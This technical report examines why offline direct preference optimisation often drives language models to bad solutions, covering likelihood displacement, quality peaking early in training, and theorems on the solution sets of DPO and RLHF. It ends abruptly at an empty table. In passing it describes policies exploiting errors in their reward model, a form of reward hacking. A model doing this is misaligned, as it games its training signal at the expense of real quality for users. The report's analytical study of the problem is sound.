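# Why offline direct preference optimisation often ends in bad solutions, and what theory about its solutions does not explain

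## What offline DPO optimises and what counts as a bad solution

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on a fixed collection of comparisons, each of which records that people preferred one response to another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to make a chatbot answer as people want. In the paper's tests on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the RLHF model's. Other researchers then noticed something odd in their own runs, where the probability of the preferred responses often fell along with the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The formula for the loss, which can be derived from RLHF with a little algebra,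 shows how both can fall at once.

### Policies, preferences and rewards

A language model takes a prompt x and writes a response y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model treated as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so if one response becomes less likely, others must become more likely. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with their logarithms (natural logarithms in this report).

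Preference training usually starts from a model that has already learned to imitate good responses through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, the baseline for measuring all later change. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred response y+ and a dispreferred response y-. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred response apologises and names a new deadline, while the dispreferred one advises saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

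To get from such choices to something a computer can maximise, both RLHF and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response a hidden reward r(x,y) and makes the chance that one response wins depend only on the difference in reward:

P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities. This model of preferences is a simplification, because no reward function can reproduce preferences that run in a circle. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people each have a consistent ranking, but together they prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1, each by two to one.

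### The RLHF objective

RLHF has two stages after SFT. In the first, a separate network, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. In the second, the policy trains to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses that the policy itself writes. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

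KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), summed over all responses y.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree. It is 0.37 if the reference policy splits its probability 50/50 between two responses and the trained policy splits it 90/10, and it is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy can never write. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty to keep the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and to stop it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

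The standard algorithm for the second stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score at each token. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that did better than expected, lowers the probability of the others, and caps how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability. The slightly altered policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats.

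This kind of training is online, because the data come from the model as it changes. DPO in its original form is offline, making repeated passes over a fixed dataset. Separately, data are on-policy if the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy otherwise. In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference policy writes both responses and people label them, so the data are on-policy for the first update and slightly less so after each step. They note that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets. These often contain responses from other models. There are also intermediate forms. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) uses "online DPO" for a loop that draws a fresh pair from the current policy each round, and "iterative DPO" for one that draws large batches and updates the policy fewer times.

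### From the objective to the DPO loss

Suppose for a moment that the reward r is known. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is then

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one line. With this definition the objective for a prompt equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π_r. So the optimum is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. If two responses start out equally likely and have rewards 1 and 0, the better one ends at 73% with β = 1, at 88% with β = 0.5 and at 99.995% with β = 0.1.

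Nobody can compute Z(x), since it runs over every possible response, and that is one reason why RLHF needs reinforcement learning. DPO avoids the sum by turning the formula round. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels. The chance that y+ beats y- now depends on nothing but probabilities under two policies. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy π in place of π_r and chose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Writing r̂(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the loss is

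L = −E[log σ(m)], with m = r̂(y+) − r̂(y-),

where E is now the average over the dataset. The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward and m is the margin. Minimising L takes no reward model and no sampling during training, which is why DPO needs less memory than PPO and is much easier to implement. Nor does the change of variables rule out any reward function, as long as π_ref gives every response some probability: Rafailov and colleagues proved that among all rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form of r̂.

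The gradient, the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, is

∇L = −β E[σ(−m) (∇log π(y+|x) − ∇log π(y-|x))].

Training steps against this gradient, which pushes the likelihood of y+ up and that of y- down with a strength of βσ(−m). At the start π equals π_ref, so every margin is zero and σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair. It is 0.05 for a pair that the policy has learned to a margin of 3, and 0.95 for a pair that it gets wrong by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues described the effect as raising the likelihood of preferred responses and lowering that of dispreferred ones. This is a reasonable intuition, but both responses depend on the same parameters, so a step that lowers the likelihood of y- can also lower that of y+.

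In the RLHF objective, β sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. In the DPO loss, it acts more like a conversion factor between log-probabilities and reward. To reach a margin of 2, the log-probability gap between y+ and y- has to grow by 2/β. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the gap has to grow by 20, which multiplies the odds between the two responses by nearly 500 million. At β = 0.5, their setting for summarisation, the odds change by a factor of 55. With a small β, the policy can therefore move far from the reference before the gradient shrinks, and the loss has no KL term to limit that movement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) notes that PPO includes the penalty in the reward throughout training, whereas DPO enforces it only at the optimal solution and not on the policies reached along the way.

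### One margin, many policies

The loss depends on the two responses only through the margin, and the margin depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Raising log π(y+) by 1 while log π(y-) stays put widens the gap by 1. Lowering log π(y+) by 3 and log π(y-) by 4 also widens it by 1. For a prompt on which y+ and y- each start with a probability of 0.2, and with β = 0.1, the outcomes are these:

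| | y+ | y- | All other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.693 |
| log π(y+) up by 1 | 0.544 | 0.200 | 0.256 | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| log π(y+) down by 3, log π(y-) down by 4 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.986 | 0.1 | 0.644 |

DPO can assign the same loss to a policy that gives the preferred response more than half the time and to one that gives neither the preferred nor the rejected response 99% of the time.

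### Three meanings of "bad"

The literature uses "bad" for at least three different outcomes, so calling the last row of the table a failure is not specific enough.

In one kind of bad solution, preferred responses become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and defined it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports the effect on test data.

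Probability can also move to responses absent from the data. With a single pair per prompt, displacement makes this unavoidable. If y+ falls while the gap grows, y- must fall too, and the probability they lose goes to responses that nobody compared. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that this happens whenever the changes in the two probabilities sum to less than zero, so it can happen without displacement. For example, if y+ rises from 0.20 to 0.21 while y- drops from 0.20 to 0.01, the other responses gain 18 percentage points. The comparisons contain no direct evidence about whether the responses that gained probability are good. The shift isn't harmful in itself, though, since almost everything a useful model writes is absent from its preference data.

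For a user, a solution is bad when the trained model's responses earn a lower average reward, by the true standard, than those of the model it started from. Researchers estimate this reward with win rates from human or model judges, or with scores on tasks that have right answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the expected reward even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

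Displacement does not imply a worse model. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to prefer the token "Yes" to "No" in ten runs, each on a different single prompt. On average, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point. The tokens that gained notable probability were "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front, which a reader would hardly distinguish from the original. They call such cases benign. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained notable probability, a result they call catastrophic. A plot of the preferred token's probability would look much the same in both experiments, so displacement alone doesn't show whether a run went wrong.

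Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use another standard in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They call a policy undesirable if it has raised the probability of y+ relative to y-, compared with the reference policy, but still gives y- the higher probability. For example, if y- starts out 55 times as likely as y+ and ends up 2.7 times as likely, the loss has fallen but the order is still wrong. This is a weaker criticism, because such a policy may well be better than the one it started from. Yang and colleagues also note that the exact RLHF optimum can have the same property when the reference policy favours y- strongly enough.

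### Existence and selection

The DPO loss is known to have bad minimisers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives one for a case with three responses, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the learned policy can be arbitrary on outputs that the data do not cover. These results describe which policies attain the lowest loss, but they do not establish which one a training run will find. A run starts at the reference policy, takes a limited number of small steps and stops. Where it stops, and therefore whether runs tend to end in bad solutions, depends on the starting point, the data, the network and the optimiser settings.

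Yang and colleagues prove that their undesirable region contains policies whenever the reference policy is lopsided enough. They also argue that training can get stuck there because the gradient weakens as the two responses approach equal probability. How much it weakens depends on β times the reference policy's log-probability gap. If this product is −1, the weight σ(−m) falls only from 0.50 to 0.27 by the time the responses are equally likely, which slows training without stopping it. If the product is −5, the weight falls below 0.01.

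The example from the table shows that a policy can have the same loss as one reached by training, yet never be reached itself. Suppose the model keeps a separate adjustable score for every response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The DPO gradient then changes only two scores, raising that of y+ and lowering that of y- by the same amount. When the gap between the two scores has widened by 1, the probability of y+ has risen from 0.20 to 0.31, that of y- has fallen from 0.20 to 0.12, and that of all other responses together has fallen from 0.60 to 0.57. The policy in the last row of the table has exactly the same loss, but gradient descent from this starting point never approaches it because every step makes y+ more likely.

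A real language model computes the probabilities of all responses from one set of parameters, rather than from a separate score for each response. In experiments, Razin and colleagues found that the preferred token's probability collapsed even with one prompt and single-token responses. Some property of real models, data or optimisers therefore leads training to outcomes that never occur in the simple case. The open question is which property does this, and why it leads to a bad policy when a good one would bring the loss just as low.

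## What happens when offline DPO is trained

In April 2024 Xu and colleagues published a comparison of DPO and PPO on dialogue, safety and programming, using Llama and Code Llama models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. DPO improved the starting model's performance in dialogue and gave mixed results on safety. On the hardest programming task, the model completely lost an ability it had before DPO training.

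### Safety and dialogue

The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons in which experts marked which response was more helpful, which was safer, and whether each was safe. Xu and colleagues took the more helpful response as y+ when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Two scoring models released with SafeRLHF, and not used in training, rated the outputs. A helpfulness score of zero means that the output is as helpful as those of Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

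| Training | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca SFT only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | −2.96 | 99.9% |
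| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |

The first DPO run made the model somewhat safer and clearly less helpful. Xu and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between the Alpaca model's response style and the responses in SafeRLHF. The gain of 16 percentage points from further SFT is consistent with that explanation, but SFT on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so some of the gain may not come from DPO working better.

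The choice of pairs mattered about as much. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, y+ is only the less bad one, but DPO still raises its odds. Dropping those pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. Also dropping the pairs in which both responses were safe removed most of the information about helpfulness, and the helpfulness score fell. PPO was no more robust. With both filters, its helpfulness fell to −8.04, and the model often declined to answer.

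In iterative DPO, the model that had been through SFT on safe responses generated new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and each round used the previous round's model as its reference. The share of safe responses reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, which matches PPO. Helpfulness stayed near −3 throughout, below even the Alpaca model's. This procedure changed the source of both the responses and the labels, so we can't tell how much of the safety gain came from training on the model's own samples.

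The gap was much smaller in ordinary dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses, and had GPT-4 judge outputs for 100 test prompts. They showed each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties. GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%. This is weak evidence on 100 prompts, since two equally good models would produce a gap at least as wide about one time in five. But human judges also preferred PPO (45% to 29%), and a separate reward model scored SFT at 0.532, DPO at 0.611 and PPO at 0.718. DPO won 53% of comparisons against its SFT starting point and lost 16%, so the run ended in a good solution by the standard that matters to a user.

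### Code

CodeContests is a set of competitive programming problems. For each problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, which are filtered using the public tests in the problem statement, and ten are then run on hidden tests. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT and 22.4% after PPO. After one epoch (one pass over the data) of offline DPO, it solved none, and Xu and colleagues observed that it now wrote many meaningless snippets of code. After iterative DPO, it solved 3.2%.

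On APPS, a broader collection of programming problems, iterative DPO was the only form of DPO tested. For each problem, five programs from the base model were run against the tests, and if all five failed, a correct solution from the dataset served as y+. On introductory problems, with five attempts each, the 34B model's success rate was 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% with iterative DPO and 44.4% with PPO. The 7B model's rate was 30.0% after SFT, 20.9% with iterative DPO and 29.4% with PPO, so neither method improved on SFT at that size.

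The comparison between PPO and DPO was uneven. Xu and colleagues tuned PPO carefully, and the outcome depended on that tuning. With a batch size of 64 and none of their refinements, PPO lowered the 34B model's score on introductory APPS problems to 18.0%, well below iterative DPO. The score rose to 44.4% when they normalised the estimated advantages (how much better an action did than expected), enlarged the batch and let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. For DPO, they swept the batch size but report only one learning rate. PPO also received different information. It trained for up to 16 epochs on programs the model had just written, with a reward of 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, while offline DPO on CodeContests used only the correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset.

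These differences could account for much of the gap between 0.0% and 22.4%. They do less to explain why the DPO model fell to 0.0% from the 15.2% it scored before DPO training. A weak learning signal would explain why the model failed to improve, but not why it lost the ability to write working programs. Missing test feedback wasn't the whole problem either, because iterative DPO used test results as labels and still harmed the model. The experiments don't rule out that a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have limited the damage.

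### Both responses become less likely

Benchmark scores don't show how training changed the probabilities of the responses. Early in 2024 Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, a variant that adds a penalty whenever the probability of y+ falls below its value under the reference policy. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), DPO-Positive was motivated by a loss of accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance, where few changes turn one response into the other. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a fall in the absolute probability of preferred responses, especially when the two responses hardly differ, and reports that DPO-Positive did better than DPO on such data.

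A second early report came with a reason not to worry. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, traced the decline in implicit rewards to the choice of reference policy. In the usual recipe, SFT on the preferred responses comes first. If it succeeds completely, the preferred responses in the data look like samples from π_ref, and their average log-ratio becomes

E[log(π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x))] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

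A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-probability can only fall when the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses, and each is preferred in half of the data. A policy that moves to 80/20 raises one log-probability by 0.47 and lowers the other by 0.92, an average fall of 0.22. By this argument, the average falls for every trained policy, including good ones.

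However, this argument depends heavily on the approximation. If people choose the better of two samples from π_ref, the winners are on average better than a typical sample, and a policy that shifts towards such responses can make them more likely. The argument also puts no limit on the size of the fall. It gives a reason to expect a small decline, but not one that makes a preferred response thousands of times less likely.

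Later work has mostly confirmed the observation. *Rethinking DPO* measured probability shifting towards responses outside the dataset. A literature review in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) treats the fall in probability of both the preferred and rejected responses as an established result, supported by analyses and experiments.

### Quality peaks early

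Whether the decline does harm depends on how far it goes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tracked output quality as they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic function with a squared loss, and SLiC, which replaces it with a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones at checkpoints during the single training epoch and at its end.

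Win rates rose as the policy began to move away from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence, then fell as it moved further. Runs with a small β, which permits large movements, typically peaked a quarter of the way through the epoch and then deteriorated. The model had not yet seen most of the data at that point, so repetition of the same examples can't be the cause. The 1B model moved furthest for a given β and passed its peak almost at once, while the 6.9B model deteriorated less. IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO. The same pattern appeared with Gemma2-2B and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

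The curve d(a − b log d) described the win rates well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Earlier researchers had used this formula for RLHF, in which a policy exploits the errors of its reward model until true quality drops. The similarity is striking because DPO has no separate reward model, but it isn't strong evidence of a shared cause, since a parabola in d fitted about equally well.

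For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly was closely related to the win rate, so a practitioner cannot tell from the loss when quality has started to fall. Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rates against the fall in the log-probability of held-out preferred responses. As the log-probability fell, the summaries again got better at first and then worse. They concluded that some decline in log-probability is necessary for improvement, but the curves don't establish this, because likelihood and quality both change during training and neither need cause the other.

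Longer summaries were one possible cause of the decline, since DPO models are known to become wordy. A length penalty changed the shape of the trade-off, but performance still rose and then fell, and the penalty may have made the late decline worse.

### Measurements from 2026

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M on 5,001 pairs from Anthropic's dataset for five epochs with β = 0.1, then compared log-probabilities with those of the SFT model. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of dispreferred responses by 26.35, making them about 150,000 times and 280 billion times less likely, respectively. The log-probability of the model's most confident output rose by 5.85. Training still succeeded by the measure that DPO optimises, because the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses widened by 14.45.

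Unrelated responses lost 27.55 on average, but this group consisted of sentences from other contexts and text with its words shuffled, to which a good model should assign low probability. The fall in preferred responses is more informative because it includes paraphrases and reformatted versions as well as the originals, so the probability did not simply move from the original wordings to the kinds of rewording tested.

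The gap can widen without such a fall. On the same data, Cal-DPO, which adds terms that pull each implicit reward towards a fixed target, widened the gap by 7.77 while preferred responses gained 1.03.

The results for larger models varied a good deal on the same dataset:

| Model | Change in log π(y+) | Change in log π(y-) | Widening of the gap | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | 1.45 |
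| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | 4.21 | 0.42 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

Mouiche and Bahi infer that scale alone does not determine the severity, since the two 7B models behaved so differently. But LLaMA-7B is a poor test case, because its margin of 0.08 means that it had barely begun to separate the pairs and so had little chance to go wrong. Its fall in y+ was slight even relative to that small margin, however, so the two models may also differ in other ways. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, y+ rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B and fell by 7.33 for Pythia-410M.

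The exact sizes may be unreliable. Elsewhere in the same paper, the fall in preferred responses for DPO on Pythia-410M is 4.84 instead of 11.90, without explanation and apparently with the same training budget. The paper also gives little information about whether the decline made the outputs worse. The 410M model often repeated words in loops, but so did the versions that Mouiche and Bahi had modified to prevent the decline.

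### What changes the outcome

Xu and colleagues changed one part of the training setup at a time. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems on average when its reference policy was the pretrained Code Llama 13B, and 12.8% when that model had first gone through SFT on similar programs. The same change raised PPO's score from 13.8% to 15.1%. Varying β between 0.05 and 0.2 moved DPO's score by only about half a percentage point.

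Training on narrower data also lowered reward. When Xu and colleagues used only one subset of HH-RLHF, DPO's reward fell from 0.615 to 0.544, close to the SFT model's 0.532. PPO's reward fell further, from 0.718 to 0.602, but stayed well above the SFT model's. The subset was smaller as well as narrower, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. A toy experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses comes closer to isolating it, because every probability is visible. The preference data covered only some of the responses, and DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated uncovered responses too, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

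An explanation of DPO's failures has to fit all of these results. The loss does not always produce a bad model, since DPO beat its SFT model in dialogue and other teams have used it successfully. Stale, off-policy data cannot be the only problem, because iterative DPO damaged models that trained largely on programs they had written themselves, labelled by tests. The severity of the failures depends on the starting model, the preference pairs and the task, and on summaries it also changes within a single run.

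## What the theory of the solution set proves and what it leaves open

Xu and colleagues published a theorem that seems to explain why DPO did so badly on code in their experiments. It compares the solution sets of RLHF and DPO, meaning all the policies that each method could reach, or come arbitrarily close to, if training optimised its objective perfectly. According to the theorem, every solution of RLHF is also a solution of DPO, but DPO has other solutions that RLHF can never produce. The first claim is correct, but the second relies on a reference policy that gives some response a probability of exactly zero, which no language model does.

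### The theorem and its example

The theorem idealises both stages of RLHF by assuming that the reward function can take any form and that the policy maximises the RLHF objective exactly. The RLHF solutions are the policies that maximise this objective for some reward function that fits the recorded comparisons as well as possible. The DPO solutions are the policies that minimise the DPO loss.

Let r be one of the best-fitting reward functions, and let π_r be its RLHF optimum, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). The margin of π_r on any pair equals the difference between the two rewards, so the DPO loss of π_r equals the reward-model loss of r. The DPO loss of any other policy is likewise the reward-model loss of its implicit reward, which cannot be lower than the loss of r. So π_r is also a DPO solution.

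This half of the theorem implies that DPO does not necessarily avoid the problems of reward models. Xu and colleagues point out that an RLHF policy that exploits an error in its reward model also minimises the DPO loss.

For the other half, they give an example with three responses and one recorded comparison, in which y1 beat y2:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
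| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a policy gives y1 a probability of a and y2 a probability of b, its DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not, however much probability the policy gives y3. RLHF cannot end at the policy in the second row, because its solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite exponential, so a response with zero reference probability still has zero probability in the solution.

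Zeng and colleagues still teach this result in their 2026 tutorial, with the same zero probability in the reference policy. They attribute the extra solutions to a constraint that DPO drops. In RLHF, the policy must be optimal for some reward function, whereas DPO allows any policy. They conclude that DPO is unsuitable when the comparisons cover the possible responses poorly.

### Replacing the zero with a small probability

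A language model computes the probability of each token by exponentiating its score and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every response has a nonzero probability. The example changes completely once y3 has a nonzero probability too.

Suppose the reference policy gives y3 a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.495, and let β = 1. A policy close to the bad one in the table then has the following implicit rewards:

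| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Bad policy | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.8999 |
| Implicit reward | −1.6 | −8.5 | 4.5 |

A reward model could produce these three numbers. It would score y1 6.9 higher than y2, which fits the recorded comparison almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.001. It would also score y3 6.1 higher than y1, which nothing in the data contradicts. RLHF with this reward model ends at the bad policy.

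The same construction works for any policy, provided that it and the reference policy both give every response some probability. The implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) is then finite everywhere, and using it as the reward in the RLHF formula returns the policy itself, since the normalising sum Z(x) is 1. Its reward-model loss also equals the policy's DPO loss. So the policies with a given DPO loss are exactly the RLHF optima of the reward functions with the same reward-model loss. The constraint that Zeng and colleagues describe therefore excludes none of these policies. Their practical advice about coverage may still be sound, but it doesn't follow from this theorem.

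One could defend the example by treating the zero as shorthand for a very small probability. If y3 is gibberish that the reference policy writes with probability 10^−40, RLHF needs a reward difference of about 92β to make it as likely as a response that the reference policy writes nearly every time. That difference is 46 at β = 0.5 and 9.2 at β = 0.1. An unrestricted set of reward functions includes some with differences that large, but a trained reward model may seldom produce them.

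The strict inclusion does hold, without any zeros, if the reward functions are restricted. Suppose a reward model can only give scores between −1 and 1. The best fit to the single comparison gives y1 a score of 1 and y2 a score of −1, so y3 can score no higher than y1. With the reference policy in the second table, RLHF then gives y3 a probability of at most 2% for any β. Unrestricted DPO has no such ceiling. But this advantage comes from the limit on the scores, and limiting the differences between DPO's implicit rewards to 2 would have the same effect without a reward model or online sampling.

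Xu and colleagues presented their toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses as a practical test of the theorem. However, the uncovered response that DPO raised to a probability of 0.23 had a starting probability of 0.11, so the zero-probability example doesn't apply to it. If rewards are unrestricted, both methods have solutions that favour this response and solutions that don't. The experiment is better evidence that the two training procedures selected different solutions.

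Just as many policies can fit the same preference data, many reward functions explain it equally well, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They add that two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still lead to different policies, because the RLHF optimum depends on the size of the reward differences as well as their order.

### Solutions that neglect every preferred response

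A stronger result about bad DPO solutions does not require the reference policy to give any response zero probability. Proposition 1 of *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) assumes that no response appears in more than one preference pair and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. Under these assumptions, for every positive β, every global minimiser of the DPO loss makes each preferred response infinitely more likely than its rival, relative to the reference policy.

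The proof starts from each pair's contribution to the loss, which is log(1 + e^(−m)) for a pair with margin m. This contribution is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10, and it keeps falling as the margin grows without reaching zero. Because the pairs share no responses, training can widen one margin without narrowing another, so the loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the parameters. A "minimiser" here is a limit that policies can approach but never reach. The RLHF solution in the first table is also such a limit, since with β = 1 a reward difference of 5 makes y1 99.3% likely and only an infinite difference makes it certain.

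The divergence comes from having only one label for each pair. Suppose 60% of people would prefer y+ to y-. The Bradley-Terry model then implies a true reward difference of 0.41, but if the dataset contains only one person's choice, the best fit is an infinite difference. Repeated labels can prevent this. If three people choose y1 and one chooses y2, the loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or 1.1. Fisch and colleagues argue that their setting is still fairly realistic, because preference datasets usually have one label or very few for each pair, while policies can have billions of parameters.

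Their Corollary 1 describes all the global minimisers. If the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy is a global minimiser exactly when the total probability of responses that never lost a comparison approaches 1 and every preferred response keeps some probability. A preferred response's probability can be small, and responses that appear in no pair count as never having lost.

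For example, suppose there are two pairs of responses and a fifth response that nobody compared, β is 0.1, and the two responses in each pair start out equally likely. One policy gives each winner a probability of one in a million, makes each loser e^100 times less likely than its winner, and gives the remaining probability to the fifth response. Both margins are 10, so the average loss is 0.000045. A policy that splits nearly all its probability between the two winners, with the same ratio of winner to loser, has exactly the same loss. Fisch and colleagues call the first policy's behaviour an unusual form of overfitting. An overfitted model normally reproduces its training examples too readily, but this policy would hardly ever write the good responses in its training data.

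Raising β does not remove these solutions, because the loss keeps falling as the log-probability gap widens, whatever the value of β. Fisch and colleagues therefore say that β can limit how fast training reaches a degenerate solution, but cannot change where it ends up.

In RLHF, β does determine a finite optimum as long as the rewards are finite. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. If a reward model were trained on these pairs until its reward differences grew without limit, the KL penalty would become negligible and RLHF would end at the same kind of extreme policy. In practice, reward model training stops after finitely many steps, so the differences stay finite.

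Finite margins alone would not rule out bad solutions. In the earlier example, three people choose y1 and one chooses y2, the three responses start out equally likely, and β = 1. Every policy of the form (0.75c, 0.25c, 1 − c), with 0 < c ≤ 1, minimises the loss, because the labels determine the ratio between the probabilities of y1 and y2 but not their total. If c is 0.01, the uncompared response y3 has a probability of 99%.

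The remedy that Fisch and colleagues propose has the same limit. They fit a separate reward model, then train the policy so that the differences between its implicit rewards match those of the reward model. They prove that this recovers the RLHF optimum if the training data cover every possible pair of responses. For a single pair, though, their result gives the best probability of y- for any given probability of y+, but does not determine the probability of y+. Their "pessimistic" version adds the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), which reverses the order of the two policies in the RLHF penalty. This penalty grows when the policy gives low probability to responses that are likely under the reference policy, so it does limit how much probability can move to other responses.

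Fisch and colleagues also expect DPO to degenerate on typical preference datasets unless training includes further regularisation. Corollary 1 doesn't show this, because the set it describes includes both policies that give every winner almost no probability and policies that give the winners nearly all of it.

### When offline and online training have the same solutions

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then optimising the policy against it gives the same solutions as optimising the policy directly on the comparisons, even if the comparisons are few and cover the responses badly. This appears to contradict Xu and colleagues' theorem.

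A policy can be treated as a reward model by using its log-probability for a whole response as that response's reward. This is called a local reward model because the reward is a sum over tokens. A global reward model takes the whole response as input and gives it one score. The theory's main condition is that both kinds of model can represent the same set of reward functions.

Theorem 2.2 covers a version without a reference policy, in which RLHF maximises the reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Fitting a policy directly to the comparisons then gives the same result as fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it. Both fits minimise the same loss over the same set of reward functions, so they find the same one. The second stage of RLHF then produces the policy whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of that reward.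 The directly fitted policy is already that policy, because its reward is its own log-probability.

Theorem 2.3 brings back the reference policy and the KL penalty, with β = 1, and shows that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. It also requires realisability, which means that the model can represent the best of all conceivable policies. The theorem does not apply when the model is too limited to do so. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* deals with that case.

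The assumptions explain why these results do not contradict one another:

| Result | Reference policy | Rewards and policies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
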